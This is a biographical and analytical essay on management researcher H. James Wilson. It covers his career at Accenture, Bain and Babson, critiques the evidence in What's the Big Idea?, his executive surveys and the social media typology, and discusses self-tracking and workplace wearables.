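# The career of H. James Wilson, management researcher and head of technology research at Accenture

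## Wilson's education, employers and job titles

H. James (Jim) Wilson is a management researcher who heads technology research at Accenture, a large consulting and technology services company. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and work, he is known mainly for his articles in *Harvard Business Review* and for *Human + Machine: Reimagining Work in the Age of AI* (2018), which he wrote with Paul Daugherty, then Accenture's chief technology and innovation officer.

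Most of the public information about Wilson's career comes from author notes, the few sentences that a magazine or publisher prints beside an article or book. These notes usually give his current title and some earlier employers, and many are undated. Comparing them with each other and with the dated works they mention shows the order of his jobs, but the exact years of most of his moves remain unknown.

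### Education and first period at Accenture

Wilson holds a BA from the College of the Holy Cross and an MA from Boston College. Both degrees appear in Database Trends and Applications' *Paul Daugherty and H. James Wilson*, a note beside an article of 13 April 2018, and in Worth's *H. James Wilson*, an undated page. Neither gives his subjects or graduation years, or lists a doctorate. The two notes share most of their sentences word for word, so they probably come from a single text by Accenture or Wilson himself, and the second adds little confirmation to the first.

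The earliest dated record of Wilson's working life is from 28 May 2003, when Accenture announced *What's the Big Idea?*, a book by Thomas Davenport and Laurence Prusak, "with H. James Wilson", on how managers choose and use new management ideas. Accenture's *New Book Argues that Implementing Right Idea at the Right Time* (2003) describes Wilson as "a researcher and writer" at the Accenture Institute for Strategic Change, a research unit that Davenport directed. Wilson must have started there before the announcement, since the book was due in shops two days later. Accenture gave no starting date, and the later notes don't include one or the date he left.

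### Bain & Company and Babson College

Wilson also worked at Bain & Company, another management consultancy. According to the notes, he led research programmes there, but they give no title, dates or resulting publications. No source states outright where Bain falls in the order of his jobs. Berrett-Koehler, a publisher of business books, lists Bain and then Accenture as his employers before Babson College, while Database Trends and Applications lists Babson and then Bain as his employers before Accenture. If both lists run backwards from the most recent job, he went from Accenture to Bain and then to Babson.

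Berrett-Koehler's undated biography lists Wilson as senior researcher and senior writer at Babson Executive Education, part of a business college in Massachusetts. Executive education means the short courses and research that a business school provides for working managers and their employers, separate from its degree programmes. None of the notes mentions a professorship. According to the biography, he had led projects in the preceding year on business model innovation, social media strategy, leadership in uncertain times and collaboration in global firms. The outlets it lists for his articles, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Harvard Business Review* and *MIT Sloan Management Review*, are read more by managers than by academic specialists.

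Davenport may be the link between the two employers. Babson College's *Thomas H. Davenport*, a curriculum vitae, lists him as a professor at Babson since 1999 and director of research at Babson Executive Education from 2003 to 2008. Wilson thus worked, at different times, for two organisations whose research Davenport directed. It is unclear whether they overlapped at Babson, because Wilson's starting date there is missing.

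Wilson left Babson Executive Education in 2013 at the earliest. His article *Six Numbers Reveal the Booming Business of Auto-Analytics* cites a survey report from 2013, and the note under it lists him as a senior researcher at Babson. His subject at the time was auto-analytics, the practice of choosing to collect and analyse data about oneself in order to work better. He held the same post when he wrote *Through Google Glass, Maybe*, an undated piece on wearable devices for The Health Care Blog.

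### Return to Accenture and later titles

By late 2016 Wilson was back at Accenture. The first dated evidence is an article about the clothing retailer Stitch Fix by Wilson, Daugherty and Shukla (2016), which *Harvard Business Review* included in a collection on analytics and AI. According to the note below it, he worked at the Accenture Institute for High Performance, where his title was managing director of information technology and business research. At Accenture, "managing director" is a senior rank held by many people at once, not the title of the company's head, as it often is in Britain.

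Worth lists him in the same job at the same institute, based in Boston. By April 2018 he had the same title, but he had moved to San Francisco and his unit was now Accenture Research. Database Trends and Applications gives these details, as does *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine*, a short manifesto of 18 April 2018 by Daugherty and Wilson that accompanied their book. The Worth page therefore probably predates spring 2018.

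Accenture next added "global" to Wilson's title. In a biography from about 2020, the company called him global managing director of IT and business research and said he led research programmes on the impact of technology on work. The biography is undated, but the newest book it lists came out in 2020. An Accenture report on cloud computing gives him the same title and lists his books only up to 2019, so the change may have come a year earlier.

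The wording of his title then changed a second time. Ivey Business Journal's *H. James Wilson*, an undated page from after the publication of *Radically Human*, his second book with Daugherty, lists him as global managing director of thought leadership and technology research. NewSouth Books' *Human + Machine, Updated and Expanded*, a bookseller's page for the 2024 edition, gives the same title. The summary on Podbean of a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* podcast puts technology research before thought leadership. Wilson uses plainer words in the headline of his LinkedIn profile, *H. James Wilson*, which reads "Artificial Intelligence and IT global research director" in a 2025 copy.

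*Design Processes to Evolve with Emerging Technology* (Sharma, Guan and Wilson, 2026), published in *Harvard Business Review* on 30 January 2026, gives Wilson's most recent dated job title, "global managing director of technology research and thought leadership at Accenture Research". The subject of his job has changed little in roughly ten years. "Global" suggests a wider remit and "thought leadership" a larger part in what the company publishes, but Accenture has not explained how either change affected his duties.

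### Conflicts between the biographies

Wilson joined Accenture twice, once before he worked at Babson and again afterwards. The 2003 press release shows the earlier period, and Berrett-Koehler, writing while he was still at Babson, also listed Accenture among his previous employers. Database Trends and Applications and Worth mention only his second arrival, stating that he led research programmes at Babson and Bain "prior to joining Accenture".

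Wilson worked on *What's the Big Idea?* inside an Accenture research institute, and Accenture's press office promoted it. Because of the omission, anyone relying on the shorter version would think he wrote it before he had any tie to Accenture. Of the employers on record, only Babson was not a consultancy.

There is a smaller disagreement over the name of his first unit. In 2003 Accenture called it the Institute for Strategic Change, while Berrett-Koehler places him at the Institute for High Performance Business, a name close to that of the institute he belonged to in 2016. The most likely explanation is that Accenture renamed the institute and the later biography used the newer name, but the notes don't rule out that he worked for two separate units.

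The counts of his books vary too. Berrett-Koehler said he had edited and contributed to more than ten leadership and management books besides *What's the Big Idea?*. In its cloud report, Accenture later described him as author or contributing author of eight books on technology, work and society, and its biography of about 2020 gave the figure as twelve. The totals depend on which subjects one includes and whether a chapter in a collection counts as a book. Of the ten titles on his LinkedIn profile, seven are collections from *Harvard Business Review* or MIT Press with many contributors. He co-wrote four books: *What's the Big Idea?*, *The New Entrepreneurial Leader*, *Human + Machine* and *Radically Human*.

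### Accenture Research and thought leadership

Thought leadership is research and opinion that a company commissions and publishes to inform clients and build its reputation with them. It can involve surveys, interviews and statistical methods that academics also use. A university researcher normally submits a paper to a journal whose referees can reject it, whereas a consultancy can publish its own reports when it chooses. Wilson's articles in management magazines fall somewhere between the two, since an outside editor decides whether to print them.

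Accenture Research produces this material. Accenture says the unit has 300 researchers in 20 countries, publishes hundreds of reports, articles and "points of view" a year, and works with more than 200 outside organisations. APQC's *Francis Hintermann*, a speaker biography, gives a lower figure of more than 100 thought leadership reports a year, which probably leaves out the shorter pieces. According to the biography, Accenture and its clients select the priority topics.

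Accenture still listed Francis Hintermann, not Wilson, as global lead of Accenture Research in June 2026. Hintermann joined the company in Paris in 1998 to create its strategy research team. He is responsible for Accenture's overall thought leadership agenda, according to *Francis Hintermann*, a biography from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel. Wilson's field is technology and its effects on work, although his title, "global managing director of technology research and thought leadership", could suggest authority over everything Accenture publishes. The company also studies particular industries, including banking. It gives no separate figure for the size of its technology research group.

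### The commercial interest

Accenture sells advice on the subjects its researchers study. In March 2026 it listed technology strategy, data and AI, cloud computing and software modernisation among the services it offers to help clients "reinvent" themselves. A finding that companies gain from AI only when they redesign their work around it also gives them a reason to hire a firm that does such redesign. The finding could still be true, but Accenture has more to gain from some answers than from others. Because the company and its clients choose the topics, its researchers may never study some questions.

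Reviewers noticed this when *Human + Machine* appeared. The columnist Justin Fox (2018), in *Will your kids be ready for these jobs*, wrote that it was "to some extent the kind of book one would expect" from senior people at a large consulting firm. The authors' earnings are a lesser concern because, according to Accenture, they give their royalties to education and retraining programmes. The company still benefits through its reputation and its clients.

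The same employer gives Wilson better access to companies than most academics could get. *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, a 2017 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, is based on Accenture's own study of more than 1,000 large companies. Daugherty and Wilson drew on a survey of 1,090 companies and 450 case studies for their 2018 manifesto. A research group inside a consultancy can pay for surveys of that size and reach managers through colleagues who already work with them. However, outside readers often cannot see the underlying data.

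The article of January 2026 has both features. Wilson's co-authors were Manish Sharma, Accenture's chief strategy and services officer, and Lan Guan, its chief AI and data officer, so two of the three authors hold executive posts outside research. They recommend that companies redesign their processes continuously and let AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) run them. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 senior executives, 87% agreed that such agents are bringing a new era of process transformation, but only 20% reported that their own organisation was already redesigning processes with AI at the core. Sharma and colleagues also claim that more than four in ten working hours go into coordination, handling information and similar work, but they cite their own unpublished analysis, which nobody outside Accenture can check. Their company examples are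 easier to trace. They report that BMW cut the time it takes to validate a new car model on the production line from four weeks to three days, with a link to BMW's press office, and they link the results from a Unilever factory in India to Unilever's news pages. These are still the companies' own accounts of their success.

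## Interviews and a ranking of business thinkers in What's the Big Idea?

In 2003, Harvard Business School Press published *What's the Big Idea?*, which Wilson worked on during his first period at Accenture. The book's evidence consists of interviews with managers, comparisons of companies and a ranking of 200 well-known business thinkers.

### Authors and credit

Davenport, then Wilson's director at Accenture, has a doctorate in sociology from Harvard and had spent two decades moving between universities and consulting firms. Laurence Prusak was a researcher and consultant. In 1998 the two published *Working Knowledge*, a best-seller on how organisations manage what they know.

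The title page of *What's the Big Idea?* (2003) credits "Thomas H. Davenport, Laurence Prusak" and then "with H. James Wilson". In publishing, "with" usually marks a contributor who ranks below the main authors. Davenport names only Prusak as co-author on his *Curriculum Vitae*. But Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Notable Books* (2003) lists all three men as equals, and Wilson's later biographies call him a co-author.

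The best evidence of Wilson's role concerns the ranking. *The Wall Street Journal* published an updated version in 2008, and Klein's *Top Business Gurus* (2008) reproduced the newspaper's note on its method. The note names Davenport and Wilson as the compilers and adds that "the duo" had compiled the similar ranking in the 2003 book. Accenture (2002) had credited a first version of the list only to "a team of Institute researchers" under Davenport, who spent seven months on the study.

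Wilson also shared credit for an article about the interviews that *Harvard Business Review* published in February 2003. Creativity at Work, a website on innovation, attributes it to Davenport, Prusak and Wilson. Davenport's CV lists John C. Beck as the co-author, but this is probably a mistake, since Davenport wrote several other pieces with Beck in those years. No source records whether Wilson conducted any of the interviews or which of the book's chapters he drafted.

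### Idea practitioners

Davenport and his co-authors argue that the famous management writers known as "gurus" get too much of the credit for new ideas. They say more of it belongs to idea practitioners, the managers who find new ideas, adapt them and put them to use inside an organisation. Few of these managers do this as part of their official job.

Creativity at Work summarises how these managers introduce ideas. They read a great deal of management literature, go to conferences and are often friendly with gurus. When an idea looks promising, they tailor it to their organisation and promote it to senior executives, middle managers and the rank and file. Finally, they help run small experiments, and if those succeed, they step back and let others carry out the full version.

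To judge an idea, a manager first asks whether it serves efficiency, effectiveness or innovation, and some ideas serve more than one of these aims. Brown (2003), in *Sometimes a Great Notion*, a review for the magazine *CIO Insight*, gives the examples of benchmarking (measuring one's own operations against those of other companies) for efficiency, brand management for effectiveness and brainstorming for innovation. The same three words help managers sell an idea, because the most successful practitioners describe it in whatever terms their executives already favour. Timing also matters, and "Sell no idea before its time" is one of eight lessons from the book that *Fast Company* magazine printed and Outils Froids' *RessourcesCreativite* lists.

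According to Accenture, the authors think business ideas can improve an organisation's performance, for example by cutting costs or raising market share. Such ideas can also give it legitimacy by showing investors or customers that it is trying to improve, whether or not it is. If a company can benefit from being seen to adopt an idea that doesn't work, an idea's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Practitioners also borrow legitimacy from outside consultants, whose reputations make a proposal easier to sell. Accenture is itself a consultancy, so it had an interest in publishing this observation.

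The authors therefore advise employers to find their idea practitioners, give them a recognised role, praise them in public and tolerate some failures. Ericsson had a group devoted to importing ideas for improving the business, and General Electric (GE) made sure that the leaders of such projects were promoted. The authors consider visible support from the chief executive the most important factor in an idea's success. In a 2007 interview with Bob Morris, Davenport added that most companies take on too many ideas at once and have no way of monitoring them. He named GE under Jack Welch as the main exception.

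### Reengineering

One chapter of the book covers the history of reengineering, and another covers the history of knowledge management. Davenport had promoted both ideas, so he knew the material well but was hardly a neutral judge of it.

Reengineering means redesigning a company's processes from scratch in the hope of a dramatic gain in cost, quality or speed. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, brought it to *Harvard Business Review* readers with the slogan "Don't Automate, Obliterate". A textbook chapter, *Business process re-engineering*, uses the example of credit checks. An ordinary improvement project would make the checks faster, while a reengineering team would ask whether to do them at all, since they might cost more than the bad debts they prevent.

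The columnist Art Kleiner told the movement's history in *Revisiting Reengineering*, published in strategy+business. He counted Davenport among its three most influential founders, along with Michael Hammer, a former computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and James Champy, president of the consulting firm CSC Index. In the mid-1980s they began collecting stories of companies that had redesigned their work. Ford had 500 clerks paying suppliers' bills, while Mazda had only a handful. Ford eliminated its invoice process and three-quarters of those jobs.

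*Business Process Reengineering*, a paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, cites a CSC Index survey that found 69% of US companies had some reengineering under way by 1994. CSC Index sold reengineering, so it had a reason to report a high figure. A Louis Harris poll two years later found that a similar share, 60%, were reengineering, mainly to cut costs.

Kleiner writes that 70% or more of reengineering projects made things worse, citing a series of unnamed studies. Davenport's own doubts began around 1994, when Pacific Bell announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. He knew that the company's designs were nowhere near complete enough to show how many people it would need. From 1995, all three founders publicly apologised for forgetting about people, Davenport in a *Fast Company* article titled "The Fad that Forgot People".

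In a later *Fast Company* interview, excerpted in *Competing by Brain* (Jain, 2004), Davenport used the book's terms to argue that reengineering could have served efficiency, effectiveness and innovation together, but companies used it only for efficiency. The Louis Harris poll fits that account. The Ford story fits it less well, because one of the founders' own showcase examples was a large cut in staff. Companies that used reengineering to cut jobs were following that example, even if the founders had hoped for more.

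### "No bad management ideas"

Davenport and Prusak's general conclusion is that "there are no bad management ideas, only ideas managed badly." In a description reprinted in LeadershipNow's *What's the Big Idea?*, the publisher goes further and promises that they "prove" there are no faddish ideas, only faddish ways of adopting them.

Taken literally, the claim can't be refuted by any evidence, because a project's success counts as proof that the idea was good and its failure counts as proof that the company managed it badly. Accenture also gave a more careful version, that every idea has potential for certain companies if they implement it correctly. This is no easier to refute, since a single success anywhere would confirm it for a given idea and any number of failures elsewhere wouldn't disprove it.

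To test the claim, researchers would have to define good management of an idea before they knew the results, then compare companies that met the definition with similar companies that never adopted the idea. If the first group did no better, the idea was bad. Researchers would also have to count how many companies met the definition, because an idea that only a few can carry out well is unlikely to help the rest, even if it is good in theory.

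Reengineering is almost a counterexample. The book's practitioners begin with small experiments, but Hammer insisted that reengineering "can't be carried out in small and cautious steps". A company that followed Hammer would therefore have broken the book's rules for managing an idea well. Kleiner makes a related criticism, which implies that part of the fault lay in the idea itself: programmers expect to spend half their time removing errors, but Hammer's all-or-nothing approach left no time for it.

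Davenport could answer that Hammer's version was only one form of a sound idea, because in 1994 he and Donna Stoddard had challenged the view that redesign must start from a clean sheet. But if "the idea" means whatever remains after removing the parts that failed, then by definition it cannot be bad.

The attitude also makes it easier for managers to dismiss evidence. In *Robert I. Sutton*, an interview about evidence-based management, Pearlman reports the complaint that everyone considering a merger either pretends not to believe the evidence or says "it can't happen to them". Managers who blame all earlier failures on bad management have a reason to think it can't.

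Companies had been through total quality management, reengineering and knowledge management in quick succession, and many managers had come to regard new ideas as fads. *What's the Big Idea?* argued against this view. Strassmann (1994), in *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering*, had called reengineering a repackaging of old industrial engineering methods and likened it to a coup d'état. Davenport conceded the first point, telling *Fast Company* that no big idea is truly new and that the parts of reengineering existed before anyone combined them. He advised idea practitioners not to point this out to the people they were trying to persuade, though he also wanted them to be honest about how difficult an idea would be.

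Davenport and Prusak argued that an idea shouldn't be rejected because parts of it are old, and that a company that ignored every fashionable idea would fall behind its competitors. Later events gave them some support. Champy and Weger (2005), in *Reengineering*, reported that the method had gone "from fad to flop" and then recovered, with some 61% of companies using it. Champy had an interest in the method's success, however, and the figure doesn't show whether those companies benefited. The case against blanket cynicism is still sound, because a manager can accept that some ideas are bad and judge each new one on its merits.

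### Interviews and company comparisons

The authors interviewed more than 100 idea practitioners in various industries. According to Brown, they looked for people with "notable successes" in introducing ideas. Interviewing such people is a sensible way to learn how they work, but it cannot show that their methods caused their success.

Suppose 1,000 managers read widely, tailor an idea, sell it to their executives and start with a small trial, and 100 of them succeed. Interviews with those 100 would find the same habits in every one, but so would interviews with the 900 who failed. Without the second group, nobody can tell whether the habits help. The emphasis on support from the chief executive is also questionable, because chief executives may visibly back projects that are already going well.

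Accenture nevertheless announced that the research "shows" that companies which implement new management ideas continuously outperform their competitors. That claim requires data on companies, including those that adopted few ideas. The book opens by comparing two famous American rivals, which Accenture did not name. One had been run by scientists and engineers with little interest in business ideas, and was floundering despite its innovative products. The other pursued such ideas avidly and had become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

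The authors knew how both companies had turned out when they picked them, and any two companies differ in many ways besides their interest in ideas. A rich company can also afford to try more ideas, so success may have led to the ideas. Better evidence would come from a company that introduced an idea in some randomly chosen divisions first and compared them with the others.

### The ranking of business gurus

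The ranking follows a method that Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal theorist, had used in *Public Intellectuals* (2001). For the first version, Accenture drew up about 300 names from earlier guru lists, leading business books and popular *Harvard Business Review* articles. The researchers counted each person's Google hits, mentions in the Lexis/Nexis news databases over five years and citations in scholarly journals. They ranked everyone on each count and added the three positions together:

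score = web rank + media rank + citation rank

The person with the lowest score ranks first. Adding ranks discards the size of the gaps between people and favours those who do fairly well on every measure. Someone placed 1st, 1st and 100th scores 102 and finishes behind someone placed 30th three times, who scores 90. Bill Gates led both the web and media counts in 2002 but came only 19th overall, presumably because scholars seldom cited him.

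Michael Porter, the Harvard professor of strategy, came first in both the 2002 ranking and the book's longer list of 200. Tom Peters and Robert Reich tied for second in 2002, ahead of Peter Drucker. Davenport himself was 24th in 2002 and 23rd in the book. Accenture reported that the authors called the result an "objective evaluation" of the gurus' impact. The counting was objective, but the initial names came from what Accenture described as "subjective guru rankings".

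The counts also include fame that has little to do with management. Davenport was surprised that Reich, a former US labour secretary, ranked so high, and attributed this to his standing as a public intellectual. He thought Drucker had lost ground because he got fewer hits outside business. Porchlight Books' *The Wall Street Journal Business Gurus List* made the same objection to the 2008 version, which ranked Gates third, arguing that people talk about him constantly but few managers look to him for advice.

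Web searches for common names also returned pages about other people, so in 2008 the researchers checked the first 100 results for each of 110 gurus and reduced each guru's total by the share about the wrong person. In the worst case, 98 of the 100 results were wrong, so the estimate for that guru was based on two correct pages.

Davenport and Prusak soon produced a very different list. For *Harvard Business Review* in December 2003, they asked the 200 gurus who had influenced them most. Drucker came first and the Stanford social scientist James March second, according to the results reproduced in a forum post titled *From the Harvard Business Review*. March had been 43rd in Accenture's 2002 ranking, while Porter, who had topped it, now tied for tenth with ten others. Visibility is evidently different from influence on other thinkers. Accenture had described the book's list as one of gurus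 who influence idea practitioners, but none of the three counts measures that. The authors could have asked the 100 or more practitioners they interviewed who had influenced them.

### Reviews

Brown recommended the book in May 2003 mainly as a way for busy managers to find ideas with less reading. He thought the profiles of practitioners added little and found the book's organisation "far from intuitive". He also questioned a ranking that put the futurist Alvin Toffler 8th and Steve Kerr, the long-time head of GE's learning centre, 181st, but pointed out that readers at least got 200 leads. Kerr had supplied a favourable quotation for the book's publicity. Stanford Social Innovation Review welcomed that the book did not offer one strategy as the answer for every company.

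In undated reviews, two reviewers disagreed about how useful the book was. Ball, in *Book Review*, suggested it to staff who could not persuade their bosses to pay for a knowledge management project, and noted its appendix of more than 140 ideas. The reviewer at Step Two, an Australian consultancy, found it pleasant and hard to disagree with, but found nothing in it that would change their own practice. The reviewer thought the research had produced no "startling insight" and the book added little beyond the concept of the idea practitioner.

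## Surveys and self-tracking research at Babson College

At Babson Executive Education, Wilson studied "knowledge worker performance, strategy, and innovation", according to his publisher, Berrett-Koehler. Knowledge workers mainly handle information, as engineers, analysts and managers do. Much of his work there concerned whether to make a decision from existing data or to try something and learn from the result. His company surveys and a book on management education cover this choice. His articles on self-tracking apply it to individual workers, who collect data about themselves and then change how they work.

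### Surveys on uncertainty and experimentation

Wilson and Elaine Eisenman, the dean of Babson Executive Education, surveyed 1,048 executives around the world about how they were managing after the 2008 financial crisis. Babson Executive Education (2010) announced the results in May of that year. Almost half said they were taking bolder actions than before the crisis, and six in ten agreed that they were more innovative in their jobs. But 51% also had to do routine tasks that took time away from innovation. The report warned of "responsibility creep", in which managers assign new tasks without first asking whether the tasks matter to the company's strategy.

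The executives were describing themselves, and few people would volunteer that they had become more timid. A link with company results is equally uncertain. Among executives who strongly agreed that their job had a clear connection to corporate strategy, 68% said their company's revenue was growing. Wilson added that companies that don't regularly make this connection are often more than twice as likely to have flat or falling revenue. But the same person answered both questions, and an executive may find the strategy clearer because the company is doing well.

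Wilson also analysed how 635 global companies prefer to start looking for new revenue or better operations, for example with an experiment or with statistical analysis. He wrote about the results with Kevin Desouza, an associate professor at the University of Washington, on *Harvard Business Review*'s research blog. According to Babson College's *Democratize Experimentation*, just under a third of companies growing by 1–10% preferred to start with experiments, compared with 46% of those growing by 11–20% and 56% of those growing by more than 20%.

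The steady rise is a correlation and does not show that experiments cause growth. As with the two rivals in *What's the Big Idea?*, success may have come first. Fast-growing companies may also experiment more because their markets are changing too quickly for last year's figures to be much use.

A third factor, such as a company's age, could also produce this pattern. Suppose 60% of young companies prefer to start with an experiment, compared with 30% of old ones, because young companies have little past data to analyse. Suppose also that young companies make up 10% of the slowest-growing group, 53% of the middle group and 87% of the fastest, because small firms can grow quickly from a low base. The shares preferring experiments would then be 33%, 46% and 56%, almost exactly what Wilson reported, even if experimenting had no effect on growth.

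The figures also start at 1% growth, so they would exclude a company that relied on experiments and shrank. A better study would record each company's preference first, then compare its growth over the following years with that of companies of similar age in the same industry.

Wilson worded the finding carefully, writing that companies with stronger growth are more likely to prefer experimentation. According to UW iSchool's *New post on experimentation from Dr. Desouza*, the article also covered how employees learn to run experiments effectively and with their boss's approval. That advice assumes that experiments help a business, which the finding does not show. Babson also had an interest in the conclusion that experiments help, since it promotes its courses as having "roots in entrepreneurial thought and action".

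### Four types of social media strategy

In 2011, *Harvard Business Review* published *What's Your Social Media Strategy?*, which Wilson wrote with PJ Guinan, Salvatore Parise and Bruce Weinberg in a collaboration between Babson and Bentley University. They surveyed more than 1,100 companies and interviewed 70 executives leading social media projects. *What is your Social Media Strategy?*, a student review by Agrawalla (2015), summarises their results.

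The four researchers sorted companies into four types by how much uncertainty about outcomes a company tolerates and how large a result it seeks.

| Type | Tolerance for uncertainty | Results sought | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive practitioner | Low | Limited to one project or department | Clorox |
| Creative experimenter | High | Lessons from small trials | EMC |
| Social media champion | Low | Large, across departments | Ford |
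| Social media transformer | High | Changes to how the whole company works | Cisco |

Clorox, the maker of bleach and other household products, asked customers technical questions online and rewarded good answers. When it asked about a compound for a salad dressing, it received five good replies and had a solution within a day. The technology company EMC wanted to use fewer outside contractors, so it tried an internal network where employees could find each other and join projects. The trial led to savings of more than $40 million.

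Ford lent 100 Fiestas for six months to people who agreed to discuss the car on social media. They posted more than 60,000 items, and the campaign produced 50,000 sales leads. Cisco built a platform for employees and outside partners to work together, and moved most of its training and meetings to video.

Managers can use the typology to describe what they are doing, but not to choose the type that would suit their company best. All four examples are successes, so they don't show how often each approach fails. The boundaries between types are also loose. EMC is the example of experimenting without a fixed goal, but it had the definite goal of spending less on contractors.

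Vuelio's *The evolving social media strategy*, a comment from a public relations software company, made a more practical objection. Wilson and his co-authors open their article with a bank executive who discovers that a customer entitled only to the lowest level of service has 100,000 Twitter followers. The executive wonders whether to treat the customer better, but they never answer the question. Vuelio also cited a publicist's suggestion that a company with 25 people to win over might do better to take them out to dinner, an option outside all four types. In fairness, Wilson and his co-authors set out to classify companies' social media programmes, which excludes companies that decide against social media.

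A German version of the article, *Die richtige Social-Media-Strategie* (Wilson, Guinan and colleagues, 2011), appeared in *Harvard Business Manager* the same year.

### The New Entrepreneurial Leader

*The New Entrepreneurial Leader* (2011), by Babson professors Danna Greenberg and Kate McKone-Sweet with Wilson, argues that business schools teach students too much analysis and too little about how to act when analysis can't help. The three are the book's principal authors, but Babson colleagues wrote nine of its twelve chapters, including one by Davenport and Julian Lange on analytics and one by Parise and Guinan on social networks. getAbstract's summary describes the book as an anthology of academic papers.

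The authors call the traditional approach *prediction logic*. A manager starts with a fixed goal, analyses existing data to forecast what will happen, and then acts. This works when the causes and effects are understood and the data are reliable. With *creation logic*, a manager in a new or very complex situation first takes a small action using the skills, money and contacts already available. The manager then analyses the resulting data before choosing the next step, and the goal may change along the way.

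The book recommends switching between prediction and creation, an ability the authors call cognitive ambidexterity. Heidi Neck, who wrote the chapter on the subject, explained in *The Underlying Mental Model Of The Entrepreneurial Leader* (2012) that prediction relies on existing data, while creation relies on action to collect new data. She added that the question of how entrepreneurs "define the world" had not been fully answered.

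The main example is Green Works, a line of natural cleaning products from Clorox. In 2005 natural products made up only 1% of the $12 billion spent on cleaning products each year. Shoppers doubted that natural cleaners worked, and Clorox had not launched a new brand in 20 years. An analyst using conventional methods would have advised against entering the market.

Suzanne Sengelmann and Mary Jo Cooke, who shared a vice president's job at Clorox, began by talking to consumers. They found people who worried about chemicals in their homes but still wanted a cleaner that worked. They then worked with company chemists who were already experimenting with plant-based formulas. To overcome suspicion of Clorox's environmental claims, the team paid the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to put its logo on the label. Green Works went on sale in December 2007 and had an estimated 42% of the natural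 cleaning market within the first half of 2008.

The case illustrates creation logic well but is weak evidence for it. As in *What's the Big Idea?*, the authors already knew the outcome, and a risky decision can turn out well by luck. Their account includes some luck. A European product that the company had hoped to use proved disappointing, and the chemists could make a good one only after the available technology changed in 2006. Clorox's influence over retailers also helped get the products into ordinary shops at 20–25% above the price of standard cleaners, when most green cleaners cost about twice as much. A small company could have followed the same logic and failed for lack of shelf space.

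The authors report that over two years they examined teaching at Babson and other business schools, read widely in fields from cognitive psychology to financial valuation, and conducted two global studies involving more than 1,500 companies. The model came from a Babson task force, which interviewed faculty, surveyed students and alumnae, and read existing theories. The company studies were meant to establish whether the model's concepts were relevant to real decisions, which is a lower standard than testing whether managers who use both logics get better results.

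Wilson's part in the theory was probably small. The introduction draws on a 2009 Babson working paper whose title already contains the main ideas, and Wilson is not among its eleven authors. His clearest contribution is his survey with Eisenman, which the introduction cites as evidence that entrepreneurial leaders respond to uncertainty by experimenting. The survey shows only that executives said they did this.

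### Auto-analytics

The book's advice to leaders also includes understanding their own habits and values. In "You, By the Numbers", published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2012, Wilson wrote about using data to do this through auto-analytics, or voluntary self-tracking at work.

People can track their bodies, thinking or emotions with tools ranging from computer software and phone apps to wearable devices. Wilson's article for *The Wall Street Journal* earlier that year, *Employees, Measure Yourselves*, prompted a trade editor to look for examples. VendingMarketWatch's *Auto-Analytics* lists several, including iDoneThis and RescueTime, which is software that measures how workers spend time on their computers. *new technology in the workplace* (2013), a student's blog post, suggests using such software to compare productive time with time lost to distractions.

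Wilson warned that tracking is of little use if "observation doesn't progress to analysis and intervention". A worker who finds that most interruptions come from email, for instance, might apply creation logic by checking it only twice a day, then keep measuring to see whether the change helped.

In Babson College's *Auto-Analytics*, Wilson's co-author Greenberg describes recording her energy and engagement at work for a month in the summer of 2012. She learned when her productivity rose and fell, how much time she needed for writing, and how meetings affected her ability to think. That autumn she changed how she used email and when she wrote, accepted meetings and exercised. After two weeks, she reported feeling more engaged and focused than she had in a long time.

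Her account shows how the method works but gives little evidence of how well it works. She changed several habits at once, so she could not tell which helped, and two weeks is too short to rule out enthusiasm for a new routine as the cause. She could have learned more by changing one habit at a time and alternating weeks with and without it. She also pointed out that pen and paper are enough for the method, and that an "energy audit" developed by Gretchen Spreitzer at the University of Michigan does a similar job.

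### Wearable devices and Nicholas Carr's criticism

In 2013 Wilson began writing about devices that companies give to their employees. In *Harvard Business Review* that September he discussed Tesco, the British supermarket chain, whose interest in wearable sensors went back to at least 2004, according to City AM's *Don’t fear the quantified workplace*. In *The Wall Street Journal* he described the Hitachi Business Microscope, a badge that office workers wear around their necks. Its sensors record how they move and speak, including how often they nod or gesture and how much energy is in their voices. It also communicates with other workers' badges to identify the people they talk to. Wilson wrote that companies use such data to help employees "do their jobs better".

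Nicholas Carr, who writes critically about technology, responded on his blog, Rough Type (2013). He compared the badges to the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed factory workers' movements in the early twentieth century to find the "one best way" to do each job, which employers could then enforce. Carr argued that the new devices extend this to office workers, and even to their conversations with colleagues. He also feared that once a company had turned a job into numbers, it would have a template for software to replace the worker. His only evidence for this prediction was the parallel with factories. When a reader suggested that "other-tracking" would be a more honest term than "self-tracking", Carr agreed.

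Wilson had already given managers a partial answer. *Monitoring Your Own Performance* (Griffith, 2012) reports that in *Employees, Measure Yourselves* he advised them to support self-tracking but not demand it. If workers choose the tool, keep the data and decide what to change, they have the control that Taylor took away. However, managers who follow this advice may find few volunteers. Carr observed that most people soon get bored of tracking themselves, and if he is right, employers who want the benefits will be tempted to make tracking compulsory.

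In Griffith's account, the advice is for workers who measure themselves and does not cover devices issued by employers. It could in principle extend to those devices, but only if employers let people refuse without penalty and told them who can see the data and whether it affects pay or promotion. Otherwise the practice would not meet Wilson's definition of auto-analytics as voluntary.

Wearables can record very personal data. *Regulating Wellbeing in the Brave New Quantified Workplace*, a scholarly paper that cites Wilson's work, lists heart rate, mood and stress as examples. The paper is conceptual, with no new measurements of harm or benefit, and describes research on the subject as scarce. A badge like Hitachi's, which records whom its wearer talks to, also collects data about the other person, so the wearer's consent alone is not enough.

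## Company studies with Paul Daugherty at Accenture

After Wilson returned to Accenture, he moved from studying individual workers' data to studying how whole companies use AI, and Paul Daugherty became his usual co-author. The two argue that companies gain most from AI when they redesign work so that people and machines do it together, and that companies that use AI only to replace people will make modest gains that soon level off.

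### Daugherty and the division of work

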